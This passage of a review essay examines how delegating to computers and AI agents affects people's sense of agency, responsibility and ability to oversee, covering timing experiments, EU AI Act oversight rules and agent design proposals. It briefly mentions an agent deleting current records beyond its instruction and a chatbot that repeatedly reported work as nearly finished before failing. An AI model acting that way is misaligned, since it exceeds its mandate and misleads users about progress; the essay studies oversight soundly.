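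In the second experiment, the computer responded directly to the participant, without the beep. A ghost now moved left or right to win or lose 10 points, and participants either chose the direction or left it to chance. Among the 47 of 50 participants included in the analysis, the adjusted error averaged −41.9 milliseconds for the gap between keypress and voice (p = 0.006) and +30.6 milliseconds for the gap between voice and movement (p = 0.059). Participants thus seemed to feel agency over the computer's first response to their command but not over the final outcome. Again, choosing the direction did not affect the estimates.

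After 18 trials, participants gave a considered judgement of how far they had caused the ghost's last movement, on a scale from 0 to 4. They mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ratings when the direction was random, even if they had won points. According to Didion and colleagues, people judge that they have caused an outcome when it is meaningful and their instruction is specific.

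### Less agency, or none?

The evidence that people feel no agency over the final outcome is weaker than it looks. The adjusted errors are residuals from a regression, which average about zero across an experiment, so one gap can fall below zero only if another rises above it.

Suppose people underestimate the first gap by 100 milliseconds and the second by 30. The average error is −65, and subtracting it leaves −35 for the first gap and +35 for the second, so the second gap looks overestimated even though people underestimated it. The experiments therefore show weaker binding for the outcome than for the computer's first response, but they do not show that binding for the outcome was absent.

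The two gaps also differ in how they begin, one with the participant's own keypress and the other with a voice. The researchers had no condition in which participants moved the ghost themselves or watched the computer move it without instruction. Either condition would have shown how much binding to expect.

The ratings are easier to interpret, but they support a narrower conclusion than the published one. Only the second experiment included ratings, and every trial in it had points at stake, so we cannot tell whether the result depends on the outcome being meaningful. Participants who could choose a direction picked the winning one 99% of the time, and the researchers left out the few exceptions. Responsibility matters most when a person's own specific instruction leads to a loss, and we therefore don't know whether people would still say "I caused that" in that case.

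The computer in these experiments either repeated the instruction or chose at random. An AI agent that books a trip has to interpret a vague request and make sensible choices. A user might take more credit for those choices than for a random one, or less than for an instruction that the computer repeated.

### Giving orders to people

Weak binding for the outcome of a command may have nothing to do with computers. *Action and perception in social contexts* (Pfister, Obhi and colleagues, 2014) reported something similar when people gave commands to other people. A "leader" pressed a key to sound a tone, and a "follower" then pressed another key as quickly as possible. Among 28 people, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both the gap before the tone and the gap before the follower's keypress.

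In a second experiment with 24 people, of whom 23 entered the analysis, the follower's keypress produced its own tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates for the gap before the follower's action, by about half a standard deviation. Leaders and followers did not differ reliably in their estimates of the gap between that action and its tone. The leader's feeling of agency thus seemed to extend to the follower's action but not to its effect. Pfister and colleagues caution that the final tone may have come too late, or after too many other events, for binding to occur. The same could be true of the ghost's movement.

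*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested commands with real consequences. In groups of three, 36 women took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed. One key also gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent €0.05. In some trials the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In others the commander chose, and a shock earned money for both the commander and the agent. Both estimated the time between the keypress and the tone, and participants later rated how responsible they had felt. The table gives averages; longer time estimates suggest less sense of agency.

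| Role | Estimated gap | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent, following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |

Commanders said they felt almost as responsible as people who had acted freely, but they estimated a longer gap between action and outcome. Their estimates were almost the same as when they only watched (475 milliseconds). The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if giving orders made no difference to binding as if it did.

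Commanders gave their orders aloud, so the lack of a hand movement might explain this. In a second experiment, which analyzed data from 31 women, commanders pressed a key to send each order and estimated the time between their keypress and the tone. They rated their responsibility at 90% when the agent had to obey, 64% when the computer sent a random order regardless of their choice, and 42% when the agent could refuse. Their time estimates did not differ reliably between these conditions.

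As in the ghost game, people claim more responsibility when their instruction determines what happens, while binding barely changes. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may report high responsibility because they know they *should* feel it. But the responsibility ratings could also be the better measure here, because commanders did decide whether somebody got a shock and were accurate in saying so.

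In the follow-up study *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, people who gave orders felt a different degree of responsibility from people who merely passed them on, but the two groups' time estimates, which were used to measure sense of agency, did not differ. Participants never acted directly for comparison, so agency might have been equally low or equally high in both roles.

Together, the experiments suggest that delegating an action can weaken the feeling of agency whether the follower is a person or a computer. None of them compared the two, so they cannot show whether a computer weakens it more. Researchers could test this with the ghost game by telling some participants that a person was speaking the commands and others that an AI was.

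### Feeling responsible and taking the blame

Feeling responsible is different from being held responsible or being able to intervene. Suppose a person tells an AI agent to delete old customer records, and it deletes current ones too. The person may feel little responsibility because they never asked for that. Their employer may blame them anyway, even if the agent finished before they could have stopped it.

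People can feel less responsible when working with an AI, even if they make the final decision. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators, weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked with an aggressive AI, a conservative AI or no AI. The AI's input swayed their decisions in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none. An implicit measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases. This result compares kinds of decisions, not work with and without an AI, so it does not contradict the drop in reported responsibility.

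People can also behave less honestly when they delegate tasks to an AI, according to 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants described in Rahwan's *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (2025). PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that about half the participants stayed honest when they instructed the AI through supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples, but only 12% to 16% did when they could set it a general goal. A vague goal may let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it.

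*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* links such behaviour to responsibility more directly. People who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give someone gave significantly less. More prosocial participants were more likely to involve it, so the difference does not seem to come simply from selfish people choosing the AI. Those who assigned more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it. They may have used it because they could shift responsibility to it, or shifted responsibility afterwards to excuse what they had done.

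Other people may still hold a person responsible for a decision shared with an AI. *Diffused responsibility* discusses a clinician who follows an AI's treatment recommendation that later harms the patient. The clinician may even have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. This raises the question of whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable. Ordinary intuitions about such cases can have legal consequences because, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out, decisions on legal causation often rest on common sense.

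The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for situations in which people take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from case studies of accidents, which illustrate the danger but cannot show how common it is.

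This complicates Didion and colleagues' advice that designers should encourage users to reflect on their responsibility. Reflection is useful if users can then change the instruction or stop the agent. If they can't, it may only make them more willing to accept blame for something they could not have prevented.

### Does weaker felt control harm oversight?

Aviation researchers have long worried that automation makes people feel less in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues (2012) in which participants rated how much they had caused a manoeuvre to avoid a conflict. Their ratings fell as the autopilot did more.

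Operators who mostly supervise a machine also find it harder to notice its failures, understand what it is doing and take over. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. For example, drivers take longer to brake in an emergency when they have been using cruise control. In one study, reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but drivers still failed to avoid an object in their path. Watching the road was apparently not enough to keep them ready to act.

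Automation may harm oversight because it reduces the sense of agency, and there is some evidence for parts of this explanation. In laboratory tasks, people pay more attention to events they control and remember them better. But the review calls the sense of agency only "a potential mediator" of the out-of-the-loop problem, and the driving studies it cites measured driving without testing whether lower felt control caused the failures.

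A simpler explanation is that people who leave the work to a machine get less practice and less information about what is happening, so they could miss errors even if they felt fully in control. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much control people feel they have while keeping their work and information the same, and then count the errors they miss.

In *Agency and Adaptation*, Kaiser, Giersiepen and colleagues had 141 people choose between stimuli alongside an AI avatar. Each choice won or lost money. The researchers separately varied whether the person or the AI chose and which of them received the outcome. People confirmed outcomes faster when they had made the choice or when the outcome was theirs. When they had made the choice themselves, they were also more likely to repeat it after a win and change it after a loss, even when the money went to the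 AI.

Kaiser and colleagues' study is good evidence that people learn more readily from the results of their own choices. It does not show that the *feeling* of control caused this, because people who choose for themselves also have a reason for their choice and can learn whether that reason was sound. The study measured how people adapted to wins and losses, not how well they detected an AI's mistakes. A supervisor who learns little from an AI's failures would probably be slower to notice a pattern in them, but this still needs testing.

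### When people take back control

Overseers also have to decide when to step in. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied such decisions in a form of chess that splits each move into two choices. On every turn, the player could either choose the type of piece and let the AI move it, or let the AI choose the type and make the move themselves. Players knew their teammate was an AI but not how good it was.

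Eight players made 381 such choices that the researchers could analyse, and switched roles on 133 of them. Before a switch, players looked over a wider area of the board. They also switched more often in fragile positions, where a single move can matter a lot. In interviews, they said they tended to let the AI choose the piece when there were too many options, and to choose it themselves when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder.

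Moves made after a switch were slightly worse, losing an average of 0.43 pawns, compared with 0.33 when players kept the same role. Switching may have distracted players, who had to think about both the board and the division of work. But they also switched in more difficult positions, where anyone might play worse.

The researchers treated the experiment's 381 choices as independent, although they came from only eight people, so the results may look more certain than they are. They also trained a program to predict switches from players' behaviour and the state of the game. It was right about 65% of the time, roughly the same as predicting "no switch" on every turn, so a designer could not yet rely on such a program to tell when someone wants more control.

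Nargund and colleagues did not measure the sense of agency, so we can't tell whether players took back control because they felt they were losing it. People's own accounts may not answer this question either. Before the game, players said which role they would prefer with different partners, but only three of the eight then behaved accordingly.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act deals with oversight mainly by requiring that people be able to intervene. Under *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As *EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains, the article lists five things that overseers must be able to do:

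- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Organisations that use these systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

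Unlike the duty to disclose in Article 50, these duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as machinery.

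Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require overseers to feel in control, which seems right, because being able to stop a system matters more than feeling confident. But the duty to stay aware of automation bias does depend on psychology, and a stop button is of little use to someone who has stopped paying attention. Many everyday AI agents will also fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, so their designers will have to decide how much oversight to allow.

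### Designs for AI agents

Researchers have partly tested the idea of asking users for specific instructions. In the ghost game, people who chose the direction were more willing to say that they had caused the movement. In the delegation experiments, few people stayed honest when they could give the AI a vague goal. Specific instructions may therefore strengthen both the sense of having caused a result and the reluctance to cheat. But specifying every step of a long task would remove most of the benefit of delegating it. A reasonable but untested compromise would be for the agent to ask for specific instructions only on steps that cost money, affect other people or are hard to undo.

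Didion and colleagues suggest adding "friction", small obstacles that make users stop and think before approving an action, but their experiments did not include prompts of this kind. If a prompt appeared before every action, users could easily get into the habit of dismissing it. Prompts might work better if users had to answer a question about the action itself, such as which records the agent is about to delete, because they could not answer without checking.

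Another proposal, which has some indirect support, is to have an agent's log show which steps the user asked for and which the agent decided on. This would narrow the gap between what a system is doing and what the user thinks it is doing, which Limerick and colleagues, following the designer Don Norman, call the *gulf of evaluation*. It would also help people judge their own share of the result and help others assign blame fairly.

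The indirect support comes from a difference between the two shock experiments. In the first, everyone could see who had decided on each shock, and agents who were free to choose gave an average of 29 shocks in 60 trials. In the second, the victim could not tell whether the agent or the commander had decided, and free agents gave an average of 36. Caspar and colleagues suggest that agents hid behind the commander's instructions. They proposed this only after seeing the result, and the experiments differed in other ways, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, if people behave worse when their decisions are hidden, a log that shows who decided each step might make users more careful about what they ask an AI agent to do.

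Repeated disclosure is also still a proposal, at least as a way to support users' sense of control or their oversight. The cart game suggests that the effect of a single announcement may not last, but users of an agent rarely need reminding that it is an AI. A message such as "the agent has changed the delivery date" would give them new information that they could act on.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) partly tests direct means of intervention. In the study, 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with help from a program that always found the shortest solution. They could press a button to ask for help, or set how long they had to be idle before the program stepped in. They performed about equally well in both modes but viewed the AI more positively with the timer. People may therefore accept an AI that acts on its own initiative if they set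 the limits themselves.

Both modes had a button for stopping the help, so the experiment does not show the button's effect. The program made no mistakes, and participants had little reason to stop it except to save money. To test a stop button as a tool for oversight, researchers would need an agent that sometimes makes mistakes and a comparison group without the button.

### When people feel more in control than they are

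Designs that strengthen users' sense of control risk making them feel in control when they are not. An AI agent that usually does what its user wants could have this effect, as the shared virtual arm did. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems, and designers might even create them on purpose to keep operators engaged. The review notes that this raises ethical questions. An operator who feels in control may also see no need to check whether they are.

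People can continue to feel that a chatbot makes them more capable even after it fails them. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot repeatedly reported that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of her life.

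Beacock and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or the research firm Gemic, studied people's sense of what they could achieve in life, which is broader than feeling in control of an action. Users who accept occasional errors may also be making a sensible trade-off. But the researchers warn that people may feel more capable without gaining real power or lasting ability. If so, users' satisfaction is poor evidence that their oversight of the AI works.

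A better test is to plant errors and see whether people catch them. One simple score is

oversight score = share of wrong actions stopped − share of correct actions stopped

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer can be scored by the percentage of wrong actions they stop minus the percentage of correct actions they stop. One reviewer stops 8 of the 10 wrong actions and 19 of the 190 correct ones, and so scores 80% − 10% = 70 percentage points. Another pays no attention and rejects every tenth action, stopping 1 wrong action and 19 correct ones, and so scores 10% − 10% = 0. The second reviewer's 20 interventions might easily be mistaken for real oversight, although they did nothing to separate wrong actions from correct ones.

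Researchers could ask both reviewers to rate how much control they felt and compare the ratings with their scores. If an approval button raised the ratings but not the scores, it would have made people feel more in control without making the agent safer.
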